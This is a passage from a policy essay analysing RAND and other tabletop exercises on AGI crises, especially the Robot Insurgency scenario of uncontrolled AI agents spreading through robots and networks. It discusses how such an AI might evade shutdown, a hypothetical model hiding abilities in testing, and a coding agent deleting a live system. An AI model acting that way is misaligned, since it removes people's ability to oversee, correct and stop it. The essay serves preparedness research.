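Smith and colleagues write that once RAND has enough runs of a single scenario, it will analyze them for trends and make judgments about the best policies. More runs would give a better picture of which policies players prefer. But the second briefing is the same whatever players decide, so no policy ever succeeds or fails, and no number of runs could show which ones work.

### Who pays

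RAND pays for the exercises from its operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight philanthropic donors for the Robot Insurgency work: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several are known for funding work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy has also supported RAND more broadly. In October 2023, it gave $10.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). He divided the money among initiatives including a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (*RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*) and $2.5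 million for training and a research fund on emerging technology and security (*RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*). These gifts show a close relationship between the two organizations, but they are not a budget for the exercises.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* reports that critics' main concern about this money was that RAND's ties to effective altruism might skew its research, leading it to neglect more immediate problems such as racial bias and copyright infringement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has put a lot of money into AI safety. DailyAI also reported that Open Philanthropy has personal and financial connections with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

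RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. There is no sign of such influence in the published results, and donors worried about uncontrolled AI would have had little reason to ask for two scenarios in which China is the threat.

But the statement is about findings and recommendations, while the critics were worried about which subjects get studied. A donor who thinks AGI is coming soon can influence that without changing any report, by paying for sessions in which officials spend two hours assuming that an AGI crisis is at most 18 months away. That may well be an excellent use of the money, but it means the number of sessions is not a sign of how likely such a crisis is.

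### Two Moonshots

In October 2025, Two Moonshots became the first scenario in the series to get an after-action report, in which Predd, Chessen and Smith summarize six runs. In the first turn, players learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

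In Girven's shorter account, China announces the program. This difference could change the discussion a good deal, because an American diplomat can ask about plans that Beijing has announced. If Washington knows about them only through intelligence, asking could expose a source, and the secrecy itself looks threatening.

Players recognized that they had to judge technical claims about how fast China could move and what the American company had built. They were right to question both, since a Chinese official might promise quick results to secure a budget, and a company that wants public money has an obvious reason to call its product AGI.

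Players also debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing classified data is the most worrying of these ideas for loss of control, because it could give a new system access to secrets just as its makers announce a leap in its abilities, before anyone outside the company has tested it.

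The sharpest disagreements came from two judgments. One was whether the first country to reach AGI would have a first-mover advantage, a lead that others could not close. Players who believed it would argued for a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual processes. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI companies but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

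The other judgment was how much the danger to humanity mattered compared with falling behind China. Players who thought the danger mattered less wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage over China for an entente, an understanding between the two governments that would serve human security in the longer term.

This resembles the choice in Abraham and colleagues' model of the race. Players leaned toward racing if they saw a large prize and toward restraint if they saw a large shared harm. The choice is harder for someone who believes both that the first country to reach AGI will dominate and that hurrying could be disastrous for everyone. In the model, this person compares two enormous numbers that nobody knows. Players in a two-hour meeting probably act on the danger that is more familiar to them.

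Both recommendations are also easier to make in the exercise than in practice. Players can propose an entente without saying what they would offer, how they would verify it or whether Chinese inspectors could visit the American company. When they propose acceleration, they don't face Chinese officials who have just learned that Washington is sharing secrets with an AI company and wonder whether to act before it is too late.

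Before the discussion began, RAND's briefings had made China the rival, set a 12-month deadline and given the United States a company to support. The players' debate about keeping up with China is therefore poor evidence that officials see AI mainly as a contest between states. The deadline also favored speed. Players told that China would need ten years would have had much less reason to bypass the normal process.

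The players who brought up danger to humanity are more informative. In RAND's summary of the scenario, no AI escapes, deceives its operators or hurts anyone. These players raised the danger themselves, and it changed what they recommended. That is the best sign in Two Moonshots that officials can keep AI safety in mind even when the briefing is about China.

This is only a modest sign, though, because RAND does not say in its summary how many players took this view, or whether they were officials or AI analysts who had held it for years. The staff's list of options may also have included talks with Beijing, which would make choosing them less of a departure.

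The players' concern about safety also seems to have led mainly to diplomacy. RAND's six takeaways from the runs don't include players asking whether the American company's system does what its operators want, what it is connected to or who could shut it down. Players wanted to know whether it was really AGI and what advantage it would bring. An official could easily leave thinking the danger to humanity is something to settle with China, although the only AGI anyone in the scenario claims to have built is American.

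RAND could explore this by adding one sentence to the second briefing, in which the company also admits that its model hid some of its abilities during testing. If players then switched from discussing energy permits to asking who had access to the system, that would suggest they understood loss of control and had only lacked a reason to bring it up. If they carried on as before, the problem would be more serious.

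### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, China fields an AI for cyber operations that is better than anything the United States has. The scenario takes the wonder weapon from Mitre's list of five problems and gives it to China. RAND's March 2026 report covers six runs of the exercise.

Players reportedly preferred aggressive responses, but "aggressive" could mean very different things in RAND's exercises. In Two Moonshots, a response could count as aggressive because it required the government to skip its usual procedures, which might only mean spending money quickly. Players in Robot Insurgency said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses and more prevention, even if the prevention was disruptive. In a confrontation over Chinese cyber weapons, "aggressive" could also mean breaking into Chinese networks or moving warships.

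A reader can't tell whether players wanted to escalate without knowing which responses they chose, how many players chose each one and what other options were on the list. For example, one player might want to disconnect every vulnerable American network, while another might want to disable the Chinese data center where the AI runs. Both responses are aggressive in some sense, but disconnecting networks would help against any attacker, including an AI that nobody controls, whereas disabling the data center makes sense mainly if China controls the AI.

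Games about more ordinary cyberattacks help explain why players might respond forcefully. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson report on wargames by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in which American policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack. They found that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. According to the text of the CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

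Players in Cyber Surprise start with much less of this doubt because they know which country has the weapon. A forceful response may therefore come from their certainty about China and have little to do with the AI. They might have recommended the same things if the briefing had described a thousand brilliant human hackers working for Beijing.

Cyber Surprise also settles more in advance than Two Moonshots. In Two Moonshots, China has a program with a budget and a deadline, and players can doubt that it will succeed. In Cyber Surprise, the capability already exists, so a skeptical player has less to question. A shared interest in restraint is also harder to argue for when only one side has the weapon.

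RAND has a good reason to write scenarios like this. Intelligence briefings name countries, and American officials ought to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough. These were also only two of the nine scenarios in use by October 2025. But it is misleading to cite the result without the scenario, as if it showed how officials would respond to advanced AI in general.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that something like this has happened in debates about cybersecurity for thirty years. Lawson is criticizing AI companies that rehearse the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack and does not discuss RAND's exercises, but the argument applies to them in part. Lawson says news media treat a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people are worried enough to rehearse it. According to Lawson, people in these debates also assume that Washington will act only after a catastrophe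 or out of fear of the scenario.

RAND's designers also expect policy to come mainly from crises, but Girven says plainly that the goal is preparedness, not prediction. That is a fair answer to Lawson as far as RAND's own claims go, though other people could still remember the Chinese super-hacker and forget the disclaimer.

RAND could test how much the culprit's identity affects players' responses by changing one fact at a time. The CSIS designers set out to do this with the number of deaths, the certainty of attribution and the rival's capability. In Cyber Surprise, one group could play the existing scenario, a second could learn that criminals had obtained the AI, and a third that China had built it but was no longer sure of controlling it. The group facing criminals would show how much of the response depends on the attacker being a state.

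The version in which China is losing control of its AI would be the most useful for officials, because from Washington it looks almost the same as one in which China is in control. In both, a Chinese system is better than anything the Americans have. But threatening Beijing works only if Beijing can order the system to stop. If it can't, a strike on the data center might destroy the records needed to trace the system's copies, and the Chinese engineers who built it would be among the people American officials most needed to talk to.

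## A RAND exercise about loss of control

In Robot Insurgency, RAND left the culprit unidentified for the first half of the session, then told players it was an AI that nobody controlled. The scenario therefore comes closer than Two Moonshots or Cyber Surprise to testing how officials respond to loss of control. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

Smith and colleagues wanted the scenario to cover both a massive cyberattack by AI agents working for a state and AI agents acting entirely on their own. They paired the two because an uncontrolled AI would act through computer networks, at least at first, so the government would need many of the same tools against it as against a hostile hacker. This reasoning is plausible, and the pairing let officials approach an unfamiliar problem through a familiar kind of crisis, but it also meant that players first encountered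 loss of control as an enemy attack.

### Two turns, one week apart

The exercise begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. According to a fictional intelligence assessment, other countries have reported similar attacks. Players have to advise the President on how to prevent another attack and how to respond to this one when nobody knows who is responsible.

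From the first turn, players could suspect AI agents as well as states. In RAND's outline, the government is considering both military options against "implicated state actors" and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

The attacks abroad are a useful clue. A Chinese general who wanted to cripple America before a war over Taiwan would have little reason to attack other countries' water plants. The attackers' skill also seems out of proportion to anything they gained. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect an AI operating beyond human control. The experts consistently named this kind of mismatch, such as state-level sophistication used for a trivial goal, as one of the most useful signs. Smith and colleagues do not report any player using either clue, though notetakers could easily have missed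 such a remark.

The second turn takes place a week later in the game. Players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide. The agents have begun taking over factories and are undermining economies and armed forces for no known reason. Players have to decide what to tell the President.

An earlier RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why the exercise involves robots. It warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary. In one imagined attack, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. The paper's table of threats lists adversary states, organized groups and individual criminals, but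 not an AI acting on its own. The text puts misaligned AGI under "state or state-like actors", and separately warns about Chinese firms dominating the robot market. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the Robot Insurgency report, and the exercise improves on the paper by devoting a whole turn to uncontrolled AI.

### Who was in the four rooms

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 sat in the same run.

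| Run | Current or former officials | RAND and other analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Seven of the officials were current or former principals, meaning senior decision makers, and ten were staff. The other three runs had only six officials among 39 players. RAND chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI, so an official in those runs would probably have heard another player make the case for a rogue AI before having to think of it alone.

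When Smith and colleagues write that "participants favored" something, they are therefore describing a group made up mostly of people who were not officials. Findings reported for all four runs are much more useful, because those runs include the one in which everyone had government experience. But when Smith and colleagues report that something came up in one or two runs, they don't say which, so a reader can't tell whether it came from former deputy secretaries or from the nine junior analysts in the third run.

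The exercise's evidence about officials' intuitions therefore comes from one group of 11 people, plus a few officials surrounded by specialists. It can show that a group of officials can reach a certain conclusion, but another group might not reach it.

Some of the gaps players noticed may also reflect who was missing from the exercise. The players did not know which infrastructure most needed defending, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. RAND invited current officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not mention inviting any from Homeland Security, whose staff might have known more about the basis for the list.

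### The first question was who did it

Smith and colleagues report that, in the first turn, all four groups debated who or what was responsible, including whether China was involved. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

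China is central to each of these plans, though in very different roles. Players seem to have sorted the possible causes partly by what each meant for relations with Beijing, which is some evidence that they framed the crisis as a contest between states. But they could also think beyond that framing, because they considered an uncontrolled AI before anyone confirmed there was one, and saw that it would make their main rival a necessary partner.

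Players reasonably regarded the responses as mutually exclusive. The United States can't rush forces toward Taiwan and expect China to share details of its infected networks in the same week, because the Chinese military would see the request as preparation for a strike. Cooperating would also be dangerous if China were responsible, since sharing a list of the American systems that most need protection would show China what to target.

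A small example shows why players cared so much about attribution. Suppose the President's advisers think there is a 40 percent chance that China was responsible, 20 percent that terrorists were and 40 percent that an uncontrolled AI was. The table shows how bad each response would be on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Response | If China did it (40%) | If terrorists did it (20%) | If it was an uncontrolled AI (40%) | Expected cost |
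|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against China | 20 | 70 | 100 | 62 |
| Build a coalition against terrorists | 80 | 10 | 50 | 54 |
| Lock down networks with China | 90 | 40 | 20 | 52 |
| Take only precautions that help in every case | 50 | 30 | 50 | 46 |

The expected cost of a response is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. For mobilizing, that is 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 100, or 62. Precautions alone are never the best response to a known culprit, but they are the best choice for advisers who don't know who did it, with an expected cost of 46. If the advisers could reliably find out before choosing, they would pick the lowest-cost response in each case, and their expected cost would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 18, which is 28 points lower.

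Modest shifts of opinion can also change the choice. If the chance that terrorists are responsible stays at 20 percent and the rest is divided between China and the AI, mobilizing becomes the best response when the chance of Chinese guilt passes 60 percent, and a joint lockdown becomes best when it falls below about 31 percent. An adviser who persuades the room to raise that chance from 40 to 65 percent therefore makes mobilizing the best response, even though everyone present still sees a 15 percent chance that they need China's help against an AI.

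Waiting also does harm, because the agents keep spreading. If delay raises the cost of taking only precautions when the attacker is an AI from 50 to 70, the expected cost of taking only precautions rises to 54, and the joint lockdown, at 52, becomes the best choice with the original probabilities. The advisers would then have to recommend that the President cooperate with a country that they thought had a 40 percent chance of having just attacked them. That would be hard to do, which is a good reason to discuss the option before a crisis.

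Players in the exercise learn the answer after a week, with certainty and without having to find it themselves. Real investigators would depend on evidence that companies hold. Bollinger and colleagues write that many of the most revealing traces, such as a company's internal records of how programs use its models, are not public, and that outsiders see less as AI agents move from cloud services to local machines. An agent running on a rented server presumably leaves account and billing records, at least at first. So the best time to trace it may be the first few days, when officials would also be arguing about Taiwan.

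Some players in every run wanted the government to invest in rapid attribution. They were right to, but a fast attribution can be wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of false intelligence that an analyst had generated with a language model.

### Measures that don't depend on the answer

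Players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame, which they called no-regret options. They came up with these:

- strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centers that might be compromised
- planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

A cabinet could order the first two within an hour without deciding anything about China, and doing so would make it easier for the cabinet to change its mind when the evidence came in. This may be the exercise's most practical result.

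No-regret measures can still do harm, because hospitals, banks and delivery companies may all depend on a data center that the government isolates. Players asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do. They also asked whether they could shut down only the riskiest systems, because nobody was sure that the government could or should shut down all of them.

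Restrictions on robots are politically harder to adopt before a crisis. Vermeer and colleagues say there are few, if any, comprehensive no-regret options for restricting what robots can do without endangering economic competitiveness. A robot maker would likely see a shutdown switch as an expensive nuisance a year before the 26 deaths that make everyone want one.

Circuit breakers are one way around this. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares them to the automatic halts that stop trading in a falling stock market. People agree on the trigger beforehand, the intervention happens automatically, and operators can reset the system quickly. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise. For a system that is actively undermining human control, Gruetzemacher recommends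 a planned series of escalating measures instead, because such a system adapts. The players' no-regret list would probably help in both cases, but it might not be enough in the second.

### What players did once they knew

After the second briefing, all four groups called international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China, which players had just been discussing as a possible enemy. The result held in the run made up entirely of officials. This is the best evidence in RAND's published exercises that officials can stop treating an AI crisis as a contest between states.

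But the briefer had told the players that the attacker was an AI and that the whole world was affected, which removed the main reason to fight China. Cooperation was also easy to recommend because nobody played the Chinese government. A Chinese official might have asked for proof that the agents were not an escaped American weapon, and it is hard to see what proof the players could have offered.

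They did see that cooperation would be difficult to arrange in a hurry. They proposed building a back channel with China on rogue AI ahead of time, so that both sides would be familiar with the threat and could use the channel to coordinate a response. Familiarity matters because if two governments' first conversation about an uncontrolled AI begins with one denying responsibility for an attack, the other has good reason to suspect a trick. If they have already agreed on what evidence would distinguish a runaway system from a weapon, they can at least discuss that evidence.

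Players do not seem to have settled what the channel would carry. To be useful, it would have to carry technical details, such as how to recognize the agents, which networks they had reached and who had built them. A government might be afraid to reveal which networks had been reached and embarrassed to say who had built the agents. The channel would also have to work while the agents were interfering with ordinary communications. The proposal is still reasonable, because it would take fewer resources than most of what players asked for and would lower the risk of the worst mistake in the table, mobilizing against China while an AI spreads.

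Every group also wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In every run, at least some players wanted plans to develop AI quickly for cyberdefense. They may be right that only AI could work fast enough, but officials would first have to be sure that the defensive AI did not share a fault with the attacking AI. If the attacking agents came from an American company, that company's other models would be an obvious choice for defense, but officials would have reason to suspect them of the same fault.

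Two groups discussed the public's role. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying robots that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might smash machines the country needed to end the crisis. They never agreed, but the players were working out how this opponent differs from a foreign army, including that some of its equipment is in people's garages.

### How much they understood about an AI nobody controls

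Players wanted a psychological analysis of the AI so they could judge its intentions and find a way to communicate with it. An AI's goals matter because a system that resists being contained needs a different response from one that is blindly repeating a bad instruction. But psychological analysis is a slow way to identify those goals. Investigators might learn more by asking the developer what it had trained the system to do, and asking whoever deployed it what task they had given it, than by trying to talk to the AI.

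Officials could also make progress without knowing the motive. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Someone who starts from that list would treat the factories the agents captured as a possible source of spare parts and new machines. Players partly took this approach when they discussed isolating data centers and shutting down robots, but they seem to have been thinking mainly about protecting those systems and less about what the AI would lose without them.

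When discussing shutdown, many participants thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, because a compromised robot might ignore an order sent over the network. Participants also pointed out that many robots come from abroad, so the government would have to work with foreign manufacturers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) later examined some of the extreme measures and largely confirmed the players' pessimism. A nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, but its strong effects reach only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, while the power grid that people depend on might be badly damaged.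 To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look exactly like a first strike unless someone had convinced them otherwise.

One way to shut down the internet is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the 12 organizations that run those servers are headquartered in the United States, so the US government might be able to do this. But a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agents, and people would then have to coordinate removing them without the internet. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) adds that nobody can just unplug today's leading models, because they already run across several data centers.

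Vermeer thinks defensive AI, which some players wanted, is more likely to work than the other two methods, though it remains speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would hunt it down and delete it. The second kind might need as much independence as its target to win, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Of the three methods, defensive AI could most easily lead to another loss of control.

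The groups seem to have understood the communications problem least. In the second turn, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so nobody could rely on ordinary calls and messages. This undermines almost everything else on the players' list, because an order to shut down a power plant is useless if the operator can't tell whether it came from the White House or from the agents. If three of the four groups really missed this, they had learned that the AI was everywhere but hadn't worked out the consequences.

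Another gap concerns how to tell when the crisis is over. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early would restart the crisis. Dormant copies may survive on scattered devices. All four groups wanted backups for restoring critical infrastructure, but Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone asking how they would know that the agents were gone before switching those backups on. Officials used to wars and terrorist attacks may not think to ask, because restoring a backup rarely brings back enemies of that kind.

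### What happened before the first briefing

The scenario begins after the most useful decisions have already gone wrong. Players learn what the agents did to robots and factories, but not who built the agents, what they were for or how they got out. Smith and colleagues say players wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner and find out whether the attack was an accident, so that they could choose a response and rally other countries against a dangerous attacker. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone planning to ask the developer for help stopping the agents.

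A developer could have done a good deal earlier. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies agree on when to escalate a warning, rehearse what happens next and prepare fast containment measures. They want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to protect employees who speak up. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency clearly warrant one, but at an AI company, a tired engineer might have to decide whether strange network traffic is worth waking someone up for.

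The framework in *The Loss of Control Playbook* suggests what an earlier turn might have covered. For example, players could learn that a company was about to let an AI manage a fleet of delivery robots, and decide whether the AI should also be allowed to install software on them. They could see the risk without a theory of machine psychology. They might also find that refusing permission costs money and annoys the company, a trade-off much closer to the choices officials face.

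In two of the runs, some players did look back and consider how to put shutdown switches in many kinds of connected products. They raised concerns about security, civil rights and the number of companies involved. This was worthwhile, but it concerned the machines that the agents took over, not the agents themselves. An official could leave the exercise with strong opinions about shutdown switches without having formed any view on how a company tests a model before giving it internet access.

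The opening attack may also teach players to expect the wrong warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A system could reach that point without killing anyone first. Bollinger and colleagues give higher near-term priority to AI that an institution deploys legitimately and that gradually does more than anyone intended. They cite an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug in December 2025 and responded by deleting and rebuilding the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The accident was contained and fell well short of the report's definition, but it began with an ordinary task and a system that had too much access.

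RAND had reasons to start the exercise after the agents had spread. Players have only two hours, and a discussion of software permissions is unlikely to hold the attention of a former deputy secretary. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may have rapid attribution, better-protected infrastructure or ready-made plans to criticize. Those changes would show which tools help after the agents have spread, but players would still have no chance to prevent the spread.

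### Keeping an eye on other states

Even in a crisis involving rogue AI, players worried that China or another state would exploit the situation. They asked for flexible options to deter opportunistic aggression while the United States dealt with the cyberattack. One could read this as officials reverting to concerns about a familiar opponent.

It is mostly sound planning. A country whose power, communications and armed forces are in trouble is vulnerable, and its officials would be negligent not to consider who might take advantage. Even if they believe an AI caused the crisis, they have no reason to assume that every government will behave well during it.

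The danger is easy to exaggerate, though. RAND's summary of work by Burdette, Mueller and others lists accidents and loss of control among six ways AI could contribute to a war, but the researchers conclude that none is likely to start a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons still discourage aggression. The scenario gives another reason for doubt, because the agents are damaging armed forces and economies around the world. A Chinese leader whose factories are controlled by unknown software may not think it a good time to invade Taiwan. Still, the damage could be uneven, and a state that escaped the worst of it might be tempted to attack.

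Some forms of deterrence, such as a private warning or keeping existing forces ready where they are, could be combined with a request for China's help. Rushing ships toward the Taiwan Strait probably could not, as the players recognized in the first turn. Backup power and secure communications are the easiest form of deterrence to defend because they would discourage an opportunist and also help against the AI.

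Smith and colleagues do not say which measures the players had in mind, or whether anyone asked how Beijing would view those measures while Washington was asking for its help. Players who wanted a quiet safeguard had understood the crisis well, but a show of force would have driven away the partner that all four groups had just called vital.

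## Exercises on misuse, company crises and a wider range of futures

Players in Robot Insurgency may have brought their worries about China with them or picked them up from the first briefing. Other exercises begin with different problems. According to Girven, RAND's scenarios range from economic disruption to geopolitical flashpoints. Organizations in Europe and Canada have run scenarios for officials in which the trouble comes from criminals, from a company the government had funded, or from AI alone.

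### A virus designed with AI

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, people misuse AI models to create new biological threats. An AI-generated virus gets out by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and nonstate groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

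Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI was a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. Roughly, a force multiplier speeds up the work of people who could already make a dangerous virus, while a game changer enables people who could never have made one, or leads to viruses that nobody could have made before. Players also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous actors.

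The second judgment depends a good deal on the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence agencies can find and stop nine out of ten groups that try to make a virus. If AI helps only ten groups that already have trained virologists, one gets through. If it brings the work within reach of 1,000 groups, 100 get through, and probably more, because the agencies would have so many groups to follow. Restricting models then looks much more attractive. A restriction that also stops nine in ten would cut the 1,000 groups to 100, and the agencies would miss ten of those. The two policies therefore work better together than either does alone, provided they don't miss exactly the same groups.

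That condition can easily fail. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, an extremist group called KILL-9 uses AI tools for biological design to engineer a virus. Its members include trained virologists, and it buys its materials by posing as a biotechnology startup. A company that checks its customers before giving them access to a model could easily approve KILL-9, and an intelligence agency might have no reason to watch it. Deaths in the scenario rise from 821 to more than 60 million in 13 months.

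NTI's 14 participants came from several countries, and two of them worked on AI in China: Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI. The discussion led to findings on the need for an official international forum and on how model developers could help reduce risks. Severance and colleagues then recommended research on guardrails for biological AI tools, national institutes for AI safety and a global platform for sharing good practice. Viral Uplift's players wanted some measures that sound more like intelligence work, including monitoring proliferation (the spread of weapons to new owners) and more counterintelligence.

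Neither result is very surprising given what the players were told. NTI's plan for the first stage listed "the lack of existing guardrails" as a theme for discussion, so participants were likely to talk about guardrails. RAND's designers wrote the race between states into Viral Uplift, so its players had good reason to talk about escalation, deterrence and spying. Those discussions therefore can't be taken as evidence that officials turn a pandemic into a contest between states without being prompted.

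The accident is more useful for that purpose because deterrence can't prevent accidents. The players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whether a virus came from a terrorist, a foreign army, a careless laboratory or a bat. That is a sensible first choice for people who don't know where the next outbreak will come from, but it reveals little about whom they feared, and surveillance begins to work only once people are infected.

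Viral Uplift also teaches something about control, though only indirectly. The AI in it does what its users want, but the virus escapes. Players still have to deal with something that copies itself, has no government and can't be persuaded to stop spreading. An official who has thought about that for two hours may find a self-spreading AI less strange. The most important difference is that a capable AI might notice people looking for it and change its behavior to avoid them, which a virus doesn't do.

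### European cabinets and a company they had backed

RAND Europe took the Day After format to Germany, the Netherlands and France in a program with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session in each country. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in each session, or 45 to 60 in all. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 17 current or former officials in total, so the European sessions are better evidence about how people in government think, though they still cover only three groups.

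The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the first turn, criminals are exploiting it on a large scale for cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable competing model appears with few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

Officials spent much of their time trying to decide whether they were in a crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the crisis is clear from the start because 26 people have already died. But criminals were attacking hospitals and businesses long before FlowGPT, and agencies already have routines for dealing with them. Each new attack can look only slightly worse than the last, and a minister who declares an emergency too early will look foolish.

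When attacks are growing quickly, waiting for certainty can mean facing many more of them before acting. If there are 20 serious attacks a week and the number doubles weekly, a government that declares a crisis at 100 attacks a week will act after three weeks, when there are 160. One that waits for 500 will act after five weeks, when there are 640. These numbers are only illustrative, but such rapid growth is why the officials wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand. Somani and colleagues found the same gap in planning for loss of control, where the early signs may be much harder to recognize than a locked hospital computer.

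The second difficulty was political. FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, a company the state supports as a strategic asset. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had overseen it badly and bearing the economic cost. A minister who had appeared with the company's founder at the launch would have reason to hope the attacks were routine. This probably made the argument about thresholds worse, although Shamir and colleagues don't connect the two.

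Officials also had no trustworthy way of their own to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer volunteered about its risks. The developer might be honest but wrong, and it would lose money if it told the government that its product was too dangerous to leave online. Players concluded that governments needed independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. One of the organizers, the UK AI Security Institute, exists to provide that capacity, so the finding should be read with some caution. But it is hard to dispute, because a cabinet that can't check the developer's account has no good way to decide whether to overrule it.

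One of the officials' better ideas was to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. The funding that made it embarrassing to act against FlowGPT could also have let the government inspect it, if someone had attached conditions before paying. In Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, an American company was still asking for government support, so players were at the stage when such conditions are easiest to impose. An official who had played the European scenario first might have asked that company for more.

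The second turn removed most of this leverage. While criminals were using FlowGPT, the government could press its developer to close accounts or add safeguards. Once criminals could download an equally capable model, closing their accounts would only push them to switch to it, and nobody could recall the copies they had already made. The model still follows the criminals' instructions, so this isn't loss of control. But it taught the players that a government can lose the ability to withdraw a system, which is one of the most important facts about loss of control, and they didn't have to speculate about an AI's goals to learn it.

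They therefore came close to asking the questions an official should ask about an uncontrolled AI, such as who deployed it and who can withdraw its access. They discussed other states mainly as possible recipients of information. Players considered whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Sharing it widely could help a rival's hospitals defend themselves but also show the rival which weaknesses the government had found. No state was the culprit, so the officials had no reason to accuse one.

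### Five futures in Ottawa

On March 26, 2025, CIGI held a one-day workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office that covered five scenarios for 2030. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper beforehand, which gave them more time than RAND's players get to think about AI and to absorb the organizers' view of it.

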